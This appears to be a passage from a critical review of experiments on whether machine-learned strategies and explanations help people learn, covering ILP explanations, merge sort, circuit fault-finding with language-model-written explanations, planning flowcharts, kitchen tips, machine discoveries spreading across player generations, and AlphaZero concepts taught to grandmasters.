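The first limit depends on how many programs a learner would have to search through. With m templates, p relation names, at most j conditions per rule and n rules, the number of possible programs is

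mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

For the Island Game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. From participants' descriptions, Ai and colleagues estimated that the online group could learn two rules and the students four. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules when written out in full, which is more than either estimate, so they predict harm.

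The formula is best read as a rough measure of complexity, since people surely don't search through a million programs one at a time. The estimates of what people can learn also came from the experiment they are meant to explain. A better test would estimate the limit in one game and use it to predict which explanations will harm people in another.

The second limit concerns the effort of following a rule once a person knows it. Ai and colleagues measure this by counting the symbols a person would have to keep in mind at each step. Each variable, mark on the board and empty square counts as 1, and each relation adds 1 to the total of its contents. A board with nine squares therefore counts as 10. The question "which move can I make from this board?" counts as 12, because it contains the board, a variable and the relation "move". The answer contains two boards and the same relation, so it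 counts as 21. Confirming the answer adds 1, which brings the total for a single move to 34.

They compare this cost with that of a basic solution, which uses only the legal moves and the definition of a win. To win in two with the basic solution, a player has to check that every reply by the opponent still leaves a winning move. Counting pairs replaces this search and takes less effort, so an explanation can help. To win in one, both the learned rule and the basic solution amount to looking for a move that completes a line, so the explanation saves players no effort.

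An explanation can do harm if following its rule takes more mental work than solving the problem directly. Suppose someone can usually see the winning square at a glance, but a tutor tells them to list all eight lines and count the marks in each. They now have more to remember and more chances to make a mistake. This case did not arise in the Island Game, because even the rule for winning in three takes less work than the basic solution. The harm there fits the first limit, that the rule was too long to learn.

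### Merging before sorting

If a rule is too long to learn all at once, a teacher can start with part of it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with *merge sort*, a method that computers use to put items in order. The version they used sorts the list 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1 as follows:

1. Merge neighbouring numbers into ordered pairs, which gives 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3.
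2. Merge the first two pairs into 2–4–5–6.
3. Merge this with 1–3 to get 1–2–3–4–5–6.

Each merge compares the first items of two ordered lists, moves the smaller one to the result and repeats. When one list is empty, the merge adds the rest of the other to the end of the result. An ILP system that already has a program for merging needs three more rules to sort, while one without it needs five. For the same reason, Ai and colleagues expected people to find sorting easier after learning to merge.

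Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight, comparing two at a time on a balance. Half learned merging before sorting, and the rest learned sorting first. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging generated from the learned program, and the others saw only whether their answers were right. The score was the rank correlation between a participant's order and the correct one. For example, 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 has one number out of place and scores 0.66. If the correlation was negative, the team halved it and dropped the minus sign, so that people who sorted in the wrong direction still got some credit.

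The team recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average, which left about 20 per group. People who learned merging first sorted better in the final test (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had predicted that explanations would not help with merging, because the learned program is no easier to follow than the basic solution. However, with only about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

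The order of the lessons may have mattered simply because people who learned merging first had practised sorting more recently when they were tested on it. Everyone took the sorting test last, so this group took it after only a short break from sorting practice, whereas the others had spent time on merging in between. This difference could explain some or all of the merging-first group's advantage. Giving the other group an unrelated task between sorting practice and the test would help to separate the two explanations.

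The team also compared each person's sequence of weighings with those of 24 sorting programs to see which method it resembled. The table shows two of these methods. In *quick sort*, a person picks one item and divides the others into those lighter and those heavier than it.

| Group | Merge sort, practice → test | Quick sort, practice → test |
|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | 0% → 2.5% | 17.5% → 23.8% |
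| Merging first, no explanations | 2.5% → 10.0% | 16.2% → 19.4% |
| Sorting first, with explanations | 3.8% → 2.5% | 22.5% → 24.4% |
| Sorting first, no explanations | 2.6% → 5.3% | 15.8% → 15.8% |

Ai and colleagues conclude that people rediscovered methods that divide a problem into smaller ones, and that explanations helped them adopt better strategies. The evidence that people rediscovered merge sort, one such method, is thin. Its use rose most in a group that saw no explanations, where it reached 16 of 160 attempts (10%). Each person sorted eight lists in the test, so two people who always used merge sort could have produced all 16.

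### Finding a fault with the fewest tests

The chemistry students saw the learned rules directly. For the Island Game and merge sort, researchers turned the rules into explanations using handwritten templates, which take expert effort to write for every new subject. The latest study, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), used language models to write the explanations and also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to other kinds of problem.

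The task is to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit whose bulb has gone out. A person tests the circuit by adding power at some point along it. If the bulb comes on, the fault lies before that point; otherwise it lies elsewhere. The best first test divides the gates that could be faulty as evenly as possible, because either result then rules out about half of them.

The score for choosing a test is the information it is expected to provide. If p is the share of possible faults in the smaller group, the expected information in bits is

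H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them 1 and 7 has p = 1/8. The two terms are 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 and 0.875 × 0.193 = 0.169, which add up to 0.54.

| Split of eight possible faults | Information |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 bit |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 bits |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 bits |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 bits |
| 0 and 8 | 0 bits |

Some circuits have no test that splits the faults evenly, so the team rescaled the scores to give the best available test a 1. For example, if the best split is 2 and 6, a test that splits the faults 1 and 7 scores 0.54 / 0.81 = 0.67.

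This scoring is lenient. If eight gates are in a row with a test point between each pair of neighbours, picking a point at random scores 0.80 on average. The real circuits were more varied, but where guessing already scores well, an explanation can't raise scores much.

### Three ways to learn the strategy

An ILP system called Hopper learned the strategy in five steps, each from a single circuit. It first learned to recognise when all the current from one gate has to pass through another. It used this to divide the gates into two groups for a given test, then learned to count each group, find the most balanced division and choose the test that gives that division.

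Two language models specialised in code then described these programs in plain English, and a third model combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three language models rated the results from 1 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They rated the combined explanations higher than those of a model working without the code descriptions. They also rated the combined explanations for the Island Game and merge sort higher than the templates from the earlier experiments.

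People then checked the top quarter of the explanations and chose one for each of three lessons. This check was necessary because some high-scoring explanations were wrong. One rejected explanation used a method of counting the gates before and after each test point, which fails when a circuit branches, yet the three models gave it scores of 8, 6 and 9.

Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six who were very slow. Of the remaining 144, 40 learned from the exercises alone, 62 also read the pipeline's explanations, and 42 instead read short explanations written by experts alongside the exercises. All groups saw pictures showing the correct answers, and the two groups with explanations also saw extra highlighting. Everyone then chose the first test in 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, five about finding a clog in water pipes, and five about finding a number in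 an ordered list. The pipe and list problems tested transfer, because dividing the possibilities evenly works for them too.

The pre-registered analysis found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three areas (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water and 0.41 for lists). The pipeline therefore did not meet Michie's standard, and neither did the expert explanations when the analysis included everyone. The standard error of the difference between the pipeline group and the group without explanations is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one. The group without explanations also had considerable help, because everyone read how a test narrows down the fault and saw a worked example just before the final problems.

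### Did expert explanations help stronger learners?

The team then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. In this group, people given expert explanations did better on circuits than both those given none (p = 0.046) and those given the pipeline's (p = 0.038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. The pipeline's explanations still gave no advantage over learning from the exercises alone (p = 0.75).

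This could mean that short explanations help people who already have some grasp of a task, but the team looked for such differences after the main analysis had found nothing, and the pattern varied between areas. For lists, the benefit appeared among strong starters who spent longer reading. For water, it appeared among strong starters who read quickly, and only on the harder problems. Even there, the difference from the group without explanations just missed significance (p = 0.052). If the 56 strong starters were spread evenly over three groups and two reading speeds, each comparison had about nine people per group.

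It is also unclear whether these people started out stronger. The paper describes no pre-test, so the "first problem" was probably the first of the 15 test problems, which people saw after the lessons. If so, the explanations could have affected who counted as a strong starter. This is less worrying because the three groups had similar shares of strong starters, but a new study with a pre-test would settle the question.

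### Why did the models' ratings not predict learning?

Ai and colleagues suggest that the pipeline's explanations were too long and complex for the task. The expert's explanation of how to choose a test has 38 words: note the sizes of the two groups for each test, then pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The pipeline's version has more than 300 words and introduces four invented tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator". The instructions required the model to invent a name for each part of the program. Readers have to learn these names before using them, although a plain phrase such as "count the gates in each group" would work without a name.

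The pipeline's explanation for another lesson, on how a test separates working gates from suspects, may have failed for a different reason. The team judged it correct, but it can mislead a reader who takes it literally. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds the bulb, and we add power between gates 1 and 3. If the bulb comes on, gate 1 is faulty and gate 3 must be working. But according to the explanation, gates powered by the test point and by other sources "could still be faulty", so the reader would still suspect gate 3. The expert's version gets this case right. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether shorter texts are better or whether the expert's texts were more accurate.

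The ratings and the human results also compare different sets of explanations. The language models used the expert's texts as reference answers when rating the other explanations, and the study reports no ratings for the expert's texts. The evidence that the models preferred explanations that teach less well is therefore indirect. The models rated the pipeline's explanations above the old templates, including the one that had helped people win the Island Game in two moves, but nobody tested both versions of an explanation on people. The evidence does show that people do not always learn from highly rated explanations.

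Such a mismatch was likely because the models' instructions rewarded depth and detail but did not mention how much a reader would have to remember. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may write and judge explanations better, but they would still need a criterion that reflects how people learn. Ai and colleagues propose modelling which strategies people are likely to pick up with and without explanations. This would be a human proxy model of learning, whereas the ones that Hilgard's and Shu's teams trained predict the decisions people make while they can see the help. Flowcharts and tips for planning must also balance completeness against ease of use.

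## Strategies for planning: flowcharts, tips and demonstrations

In the circuit experiment, people only had to choose the first test. Many real decisions come in sequences, and the benefit of a good early step may not appear until much later. For example, doctors can shorten patients' visits by ordering lab tests as early as possible. The rule is simple, but doctors can take years to notice it because many other decisions also affect how long a visit lasts.

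*Reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, can find good strategies for planning problems. It produces a *policy*, which gives an action for every situation, but the policy is usually a neural network or an enormous table that nobody could follow. Researchers have tried turning policies into flowcharts, picking out a single useful tip, and letting people watch the program play.

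### A strategy that counts the cost of planning

*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) used a game in which planning costs money. A monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths, each with three steps. The rewards at the tree's 12 nodes are hidden, but the player can reveal any of them for $1 each in game money before the monkey sets off. A planning strategy specifies which node to inspect next and when to stop inspecting.

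The best strategy maximises the expected reward from the chosen path minus the cost of the inspections. The principle that a good strategy makes the best use of limited time and mental effort is called *resource-rationality*. To find the best strategy, a computer treats planning as a separate decision problem, in which the situation is what the player knows so far and the actions are to inspect a node or to stop. Using a computer to find strategies for people this way is called *automatic strategy discovery*.

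In one version of the game, the first step is worth between −4 and 4, while the last is worth −48, −24, 24 or 48 with equal probability. Each of the six end nodes has a one-in-four chance of being worth 48, so there is an 82% chance that at least one is. It is therefore better to look at the ends of the paths first, although many people start with the nearest rewards.

### From a policy to a flowchart

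The optimal policy for this game covers more than 16 million states of knowledge. An algorithm called AI-Interpret looks for a short rule that performs nearly as well:

1. Run the policy many times (64 in these experiments) and record every choice it makes.
2. Describe each choice with true-or-false statements, such as "this node is on the highest level". The researchers' list had 14,206 statements.
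3. Group choices with similar descriptions into clusters.
4. Search for a short logical formula that accepts the recorded choices and rejects worse ones.
5. Simulate a player who follows the formula. If it earns at least about 70% of the policy's average reward, keep it. Otherwise, discard the cluster that is hardest to describe and return to step 4.

Step 5 lets the algorithm ignore rare or complicated behaviour that would make the rule longer. Without it, the underlying method found a formula in 27% of test runs, compared with 100% for AI-Interpret. The researchers then chose the smallest resulting decision tree, translated its conditions into plain questions by hand, and revised the wording after pilot studies.

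For the version described above, the flowchart's rule is to inspect the end nodes until a 48 appears, then stop. In a second version, the large rewards come at the first step, and the rule is to inspect all three first nodes. In a third, rewards vary equally at every step, and the rule is longer. Players start with nodes on the early part of the most promising path, switch to the two end nodes above the first +10 they find, and may then switch back.

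### Playing with the flowchart in view

Skirzyński and colleagues tested each flowchart in a separate experiment, randomly assigning online workers to play ten rounds with or without it. After exclusions, each experiment had between 119 and 157 participants. The score in the table is the value of the best path a player had found before moving, minus the cost of inspections. Hidden rewards count as zero, which is their average.

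| Where rewards vary most | Median score without flowchart | Median score with flowchart | Following the flowchart exactly | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 33.25 | 36.80 | 39.17 | 39.97 |
| First step | 22.85 | 24.45 | 28.47 | 30.14 |
| Same at every step | 4.00 | 6.20 | 7.03 | 9.33 |

The flowchart significantly improved scores in the first and third versions. In the second, the difference was not significant (p = 0.14), probably because most people look at the nearest rewards anyway. In the third, only 54% of the median player's inspections followed the flowchart, even though it guided players through every choice and they had long training.

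The control groups earned bonuses for their scores, while the flowchart groups earned them for following the flowchart, so it's unsurprising that the flowchart groups followed the rule more closely. But the bonuses can't easily explain why they also scored higher.

People achieved all of these scores with the flowchart's help, and nobody played afterwards without it. The practice rounds used flowcharts with no useful strategy so that people would not learn one before the test.

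A fourth experiment, which analysed results from 440 people, compared the flowcharts with feedback. After each round, the feedback group learned whether the monkey's first move had been right, and had to wait if it had been wrong. Across the three versions, the median score was 20.10 with flowcharts and 14.25 with feedback. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that flowcharts can improve decisions more than conventional training. But the score measured how well players chose which nodes to inspect. The flowcharts showed players which nodes to inspect, while the feedback covered only the monkey's move. The flowchart group also still had their flowcharts when they were scored, while the feedback group was still learning, so the experiment doesn't show which group would have played better a week later without either aid.

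### Larger and more realistic problems

The flowcharts are tedious because players can only use them to check whether an inspection they already have in mind is a good one. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) compared a flowchart with instructions for what to do first, what to do next and when to switch. In a test with 42 people, those given the instructions followed the strategy in 85% of their clicks, compared with 69% for those given the flowchart. The instructions group was also faster, taking 21 seconds per round instead of 32. Their clicks would have earned a higher score too, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

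This test measured only how easy the two formats were to follow. Colours replaced ideas such as "the most promising path", and participants didn't know that the numbers were rewards. The researchers had also written the instructions by hand. They then developed an algorithm that generates instructions from AI-Interpret's formulas, and tested its output on two more realistic tasks. In one, people planned a cheap road trip to a city with an airport and could look up the price of a night in each city along the way. In the other, they chose a mortgage by comparing interest rates over different periods. The instructions significantly improved decisions in both tasks.

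Becker and colleagues prefer aids that stay in view because training on a simple task rarely helps with more complex ones. But the same research group has built tutors that teach people to use a strategy without help. One tutor gave feedback on every inspection and imposed a delay after poor ones, and its students later planned better in a different version of the game. Its feedback concerned the planning itself, unlike the feedback in the flowchart experiment.

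The earliest methods could find strategies only for very small problems. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) introduced a faster method that learns which goals to pursue as well as how to plan. Tutors based on this work improved planning in much larger versions of the game, partly by showing videos of the strategy in use. In *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, Heindrich and Lieder (2024) applied strategy discovery to choosing between projects, and their tutor significantly improved people's strategies. They describe the task as similar to real project selection and the result as a first step towards real-world use. Nobody has yet shown that organisations choose better projects after such training.

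### Finding the one tip that matters most

A flowchart describes a whole strategy, including the parts that people already get right. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, instead look for the single rule that would help people most, given how they already play. (Hamsa Bastani also led the trial of GPT-4 in high-school mathematics.)

A tip has the form "in this kind of situation, take this action". People who follow it take that action whenever the situation arises and otherwise play as before. The best tip is the one that leads to the highest average reward for people who follow it, but measuring this directly would take a separate experiment for every possible tip.

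The researchers estimate it from records of people playing without tips. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards. Reinforcement learning can estimate Q. The value of a tip is then approximately the average, over all recorded games, of

Σ [Q(s, action with the tip) − Q(s, action the person took)],

where the sum covers every decision in a game. Decisions that the tip would not change contribute nothing.

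Suppose the aim is to finish a game in as few steps as possible. One tip would change five decisions per game and save a fifth of a step each time, so its value is 1. Another would change one decision per game and save three steps, so its value is 3. The method picks the second tip, although the first would correct more suboptimal decisions.

The estimate assumes that a tip does not greatly change which situations come up later in the game. This assumption is only approximate, because giving one worker a job affects who is free for the next. Bastani and colleagues say the situations changed little in practice, but the better test of the method is whether its tips help people.

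### Running a kitchen without its chef

In the experiments, online workers managed a virtual kitchen with a chef, a sous-chef and a server. They had to get four burgers chopped, cooked and plated as quickly as possible. The chef was fast at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, while the server was the opposite. Players could discover these speeds only by assigning jobs. The task was difficult because leaving a member of the kitchen staff idle can be better than tying them up with a job they do slowly.

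First, 355 people played without tips. The researchers used these games to calculate the algorithm's tip and a baseline tip, which favoured actions that the optimal policy took often, whether or not they mattered. The players also saw a list of 13 or 14 tips, including the algorithm's, and chose the one they thought would help others most. The most popular choice became the "human" tip. New players then received one of the three tips or none.

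1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers present. The algorithm's tip was "Chef should never plate". Players who saw it finished their last round in an average of 22.5 steps, significantly faster than every other group, and 35% of them achieved the optimal 20 steps, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. The human tip, to leave some workers idle strategically, was sound but didn't specify which workers or when.

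Another 1,011 people played two rounds with full staff and then four without the chef. Everyone saw the tip "Chef should never plate" in the first two rounds, and then learned that the chef had gone and the best strategy had changed. The algorithm's new tip was "Server should cook twice". This contradicted what players had learned in the first two rounds, because the server cooks very slowly, but with only two workers the sous-chef can't cook all the burgers quickly enough alone.

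Players with this tip did as well in their first round without the chef as those without tips did in their fourth. By the last round, they took an average of 37.1 steps, and 19% achieved the optimal 34, compared with less than 1% of people in the other groups. The human tip, "Server should cook once", was partly right but made optimal play impossible. The baseline tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", was part of the optimal strategy, but players who received it were slower than those with no tip. Plating happens at the end, when it is too late to fix the delay in cooking.

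The reported significance tests may overstate the evidence. Their degrees of freedom match the size of one group rather than two, which suggests that they treated the other group's average as exact. If so, the algorithm's tip's advantage over the human tip after the chef left would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, not 0.006. There is still little doubt that the algorithm's tip helped, since nearly 50 people in its group (19%) played an optimal game and almost no one in the other groups did.

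The comparison with human advice has limited generality because the human tip came from people who had not solved the problem. Hardly anyone who played without tips found the optimal strategy. A manager with years of experience in an understaffed kitchen might have given better advice.

### Did players learn more than the tip?

Few players followed the algorithm's tip, "Server should cook twice", at first, but the share who did more than doubled over four rounds. More people followed the human tip, but people with no tip did what it recommended about as often as people who saw it, so it mostly recommended what they would have done anyway. Some players said the algorithm's tip had seemed counterintuitive and that they tried it only after doing badly without it.

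Bastani and colleagues also argue that the tip helped people discover other parts of the optimal strategy. Players shown the tip became more likely to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once, although nobody had told them to. But this may be partly a direct result of following the tip. The kitchen has only two workers, so a server who is busy cooking two burgers leaves more plating for the sous-chef, and a player could end up with the right division of labour without understanding it.

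The tip stayed on the screen in every round, so these scores again show how well people played with help. Removing it would probably make little difference within the session, since four words are easy to remember. A more informative test would give players a new kitchen with different workers and no tip, to see whether they had learned to look for the job that delays all the others.

### Learning by watching a machine

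People can also learn a strategy by watching a machine, without any description of the strategy. Professional players of the board game Go changed how they played after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine's strategy can spread among people in this way and survive once the machine is gone.

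Participants made ten moves through a network of 12 locations. Each move changed their score by a fixed amount, from −50 to 400 points, and they could see only the moves available from their current location. Always choosing the move with the highest immediate gain led to repeated gains of 200, for a total of at most 2,000 points. The optimal strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach moves worth 400 each. Seven of those moves brought the total to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points.

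The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, all the players were human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation, called generation 0, were machines trained by reinforcement learning. All later players were human.

Players in generation 0 practised alone on six networks. Everyone in later generations practised on two and then saw the average scores of five random players from the previous generation. They chose one of these players to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. On each of four networks, they watched a replay of that player's moves, repeated the moves and then tried the network themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from these solutions.

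This study tests learning much better than the flowchart and kitchen experiments do. The final four networks measure unaided performance on new problems, and the human-only populations had the same practice and the same opportunity to learn from others. But everything took place in a single session with a median length of about 14 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether individuals remembered the strategy later.

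### How far the strategy spread

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the optimal strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of people in generation 1 chose to learn from a machine. At least one person in that generation learned the strategy in each of the 15 mixed populations, and it survived to generation 4 in 9 of them.

The researchers counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so "survived" means that at least one of the eight players still used it successfully. The average scores, which come from the study's statistical models, show how much the typical player benefited.

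| Average points per network | Generation 1 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed populations | 1,887 | 1,815 |
| Human-only populations | 1,482 | 1,586 |
| Difference | 405 | 229 |

The difference averaged 309 points over all four generations of learners. It was still significant in generation 4, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 60 to 400 points). The gap narrowed because the human-only populations improved by 104 points and the mixed ones declined by 72. By generation 4, every player in the mixed populations had learned from someone whose chain of teachers went back to a machine.

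Participants also described their strategies in writing, though later players never saw these descriptions. Three people who didn't know which population a description came from judged whether it mentioned accepting losses on purpose. In generations 1 to 4 of the mixed populations, 2.7% of players mentioned this before watching anyone, and 39.8% did afterwards. In the human-only populations, the figures were 1.7% and 1.9%. Many players in the mixed populations, though not most, had therefore learned a rule they could put into words, rather than a sequence of moves.

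The one-in-600 figure includes only people who used the strategy successfully. In generation 0 of the human-only populations, 5.8% of players, or about seven people, wrote about accepting losses, but none averaged more than 2,000 points. Some of them may have had the right idea but been unable to carry it out in the time available.

### Hard to discover, easy to pass on, visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can change how people solve problems if people rarely make it themselves, can learn it and teach it to others, and can see that it works better. To explore these conditions, they simulated populations of agents that could use a poor, mediocre or optimal strategy. They varied how hard the optimal strategy was to discover and to pass on, and gave machines a discovery rate 1,000 times that of humans.

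Machines produced a lasting benefit only when the strategy was hard for humans to discover and moderately difficult to pass on. The benefit almost disappeared when agents chose their teachers at random instead of by score.

A rough calculation shows why choosing teachers by score matters. Suppose 40% of people who watch the optimal strategy learn it. If they choose teachers at random, 3 in 8 watch a machine, so 15% of generation 1 learn the strategy. The share then falls to 6%, 2.4% and 1% over the next three generations. If people instead pick the highest scorer of five random players, 98% of generation 1 have at least one machine among their five, and about 39% learn the strategy. About three people in each group of eight then know it, which is usually enough for nearly everyone in the next generation to find one of them. The share therefore stays near 40%, although a small population can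 still lose the strategy by chance.

The researchers adjusted the task until it met all three conditions, so the experiment does not show that all three are necessary. In early pilots, people who saw the optimal strategy often failed to reproduce it. When the researchers made the task easier, most people learned the strategy by watching, but some discovered it without help. The researchers then hid the unexplored parts of the network so that players couldn't plan backwards from the large rewards, and removed networks on which accepting losses brought no benefit. In the last pilot, 9 of 20 people copied the strategy without error. The study shows that a machine's discovery can spread and persist under favourable conditions, but not how common those conditions are outside the laboratory.

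The machines' advantage also came mainly from being able to practise more. In the five minutes that people had for six networks, the machines trained on about 1,000, and they too went through a phase of taking the largest immediate reward. In the one human-only population where somebody found the strategy, half of the next generation could describe it. This single case suggests that the machines contributed the discovery, and that people could have passed the strategy on just as well if one of them had found it.

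The three conditions also help explain the flowchart and kitchen results. Flowcharts made little difference when the large rewards came first, because people already looked there. The flowchart for equally variable rewards was hard to follow. "Server should cook twice" was hard to discover and easy to state, but it did not look better, so many players ignored it at first. They might have tried it sooner if, like participants in the network task, they had seen the scores of earlier players who used the strategy. Bastani and colleagues describe a study in which doctors could more easily identify and learn from their best colleagues once the doctors' relative performance was public. But in many jobs, results depend so much on luck or arrive so late that people can't tell who has the better strategy.

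### What does a description add to a demonstration?

Participants in the network task learned a counterintuitive strategy without a flowchart, tip or other description of it. Demonstrations also take less work to produce. AI-Interpret needed thousands of statements about the game and a manual translation, but a replay needs only a record of the machine's moves.

The pilots suggest that written descriptions of a strategy don't always help. In one, people saw the correct strategy both in writing and in action, but only 4 of 10 could reproduce it. Performance didn't improve significantly when a later pilot made the text more prominent, but it did when the task was simplified. This is weak evidence, because each pilot had only about ten people and several things changed at once. The strategy in the final version was also unusually easy to infer from a replay, because it was essentially to take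 a loss whenever one was available.

A description should add more to a demonstration when the important part of the strategy is hard to see. Someone who watched a perfect game in the kitchen would see 12 assignments, three for each burger, and would have to work out which mattered. The baseline tip got this wrong by recommending something the optimal policy did often but that had little effect on the result. In everyday planning, an observer also can't see what a planner considered before acting. The monkey game makes this visible by turning each piece of planning into a click, but a recording of only the monkey's moves would not show where to look first or when to stop.

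A strategy may also be passed on more reliably through a written description than through replays. In the network task, each generation saw only the previous one's moves, including its mistakes, although about 40% of players could have written down the rule for the next generation. A further experiment could let new populations pass on a sentence such as "accept losses early to reach bigger gains", alone or with the replays. If the strategy then survived in more than 9 of 15 populations, or more people used it in each generation, the increase would measure what the description had added.

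## Chess concepts from AlphaZero, and what Go players learned

In the network task, the researchers knew the optimal strategy before the experiment, so they could check whether players had found it. Nobody has a comparable description of how the strongest chess programs play. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. Players have studied its games and noticed patterns, such as how often it advances the pawns near the edges of the board. But people who search the games by hand are most likely to notice ideas that resemble the ones they already have.

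Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched AlphaZero's internal representation for ideas that human games lack, then tried to teach these ideas to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). Many details of the experiment come from their earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

### Finding a concept by comparing two lines of play

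AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network encodes the position, then computes a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves and chooses the one that leads to the most favourable position.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a direction v in the network's representation. If z is the encoding of a position, a larger value of v · z means that the position contains more of the concept. To find such directions without human labels, they compare the line that AlphaZero chose with a worse line from the same search. Let z⁺ₜ be the encoding after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the encoding after t moves of the worse one. The method then looks for the v that

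minimises ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small makes most entries zero, so each concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers. The problem is convex, so standard software can reliably find the best solution.

Suppose the encoding has only three numbers, and the chosen line must score at least 1 higher than the worse one. The chosen line's encoding minus the worse line's is (1, 2, 0) after one move and (−1, 2, 3) after two. The vector v = (0, 0.5, 0) gives the chosen line an advantage of exactly 1 both times, and no vector with a smaller sum meets the requirement. The published formula requires only that the chosen line score no lower, which a vector of zeros would also satisfy, so the software must have excluded that solution somehow.

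A line can also be good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. In that case, the method reverses the inequality. It skips pairs of lines that the search rated as nearly equal, since AlphaZero may have picked between them arbitrarily. It also adds comparisons with worse lines that branch off a few moves later, to rule out vectors that fit by accident.

Many directions will still fit by accident. In one of the two layers that the team searched for new concepts, an encoding has 16,384 numbers, but there are at most a few dozen comparisons from a single starting position. So it is easy to find a direction that separates good lines from bad ones in that position but is meaningless in others.

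The team first checked the method on concepts people already know. For strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles, the inequalities held in 90% to 92% of cases on positions the method had not used. Shifting AlphaZero's encoding along one of these vectors could also make the network find the thematic move more often. This is good evidence that the vectors can capture something that affects play, at least when people have labelled which positions belong together.

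### Teachable to a weaker network, and rare in human games

To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. They kept the 3,974 positions in which the final program and an earlier, slightly weaker version chose different moves, because these positions probably require ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

The first filter removes concepts that are not useful to a student, which is an early version of AlphaZero. For each concept vector, the team collects prototypes, which are positions where the chosen line scores higher along that vector than a worse line does. The student picks the same move as the final version of AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The team trains it on some of them and tests it on the rest.

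Training brings the student's move probabilities, πₛ, closer to the teacher's, πₜ. The loss for each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ πₜ(a) × log [πₜ(a) / πₛ(a)],

where the sum covers every possible move a. If the teacher gives a queen move 80% and a rook move 20%, and the student has these the other way round, the loss is 0.83. It falls to 0.19 when the student rates the two moves equally, and to zero when it agrees with the teacher.

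After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students did as well on the test positions as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, the students trained on prototypes also outperformed them on random positions. Prototypes may therefore be good training material in general, which weakens the claim that each set teaches one particular concept.

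This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their choice of student, so it isn't clear how many of these concepts a student had tried and failed to learn.

The second filter removes concepts that human games already contain. The team ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and the same number from AlphaZero's own games. For each set, they calculated basis vectors, which are the main directions in which the encodings vary. They reconstructed each concept vector as closely as possible from k basis vectors, once using the human set and once using AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the squared error with the human basis minus the squared error with AlphaZero's.

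Suppose v = (3, 4) and each set supplies one basis vector, (1, 0) from human games and (0, 1) from AlphaZero's. The closest reconstructions are (3, 0) and (0, 4), with squared errors of 16 and 9, so the novelty score is 7. A concept passes if its score is positive for every k the team tried. This filter removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

A positive score is weak evidence that an idea is new to people. Both sets of encodings come from a network trained on AlphaZero's games, and it may encode those games in more detail than human ones. The same objection applies to the team's finding that AlphaZero's games vary in more directions than human games do (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer). Even a tiny positive score passes. Grandmasters may also know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. The team acknowledges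 that judging novelty is partly subjective, and that describing a new idea in ordinary words will make it sound like an old one.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. They first had two hours to solve the puzzles alone. They then spent an hour studying them with AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives, and finally had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments gave a wrong reason for it.

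| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Scores in the preprint |
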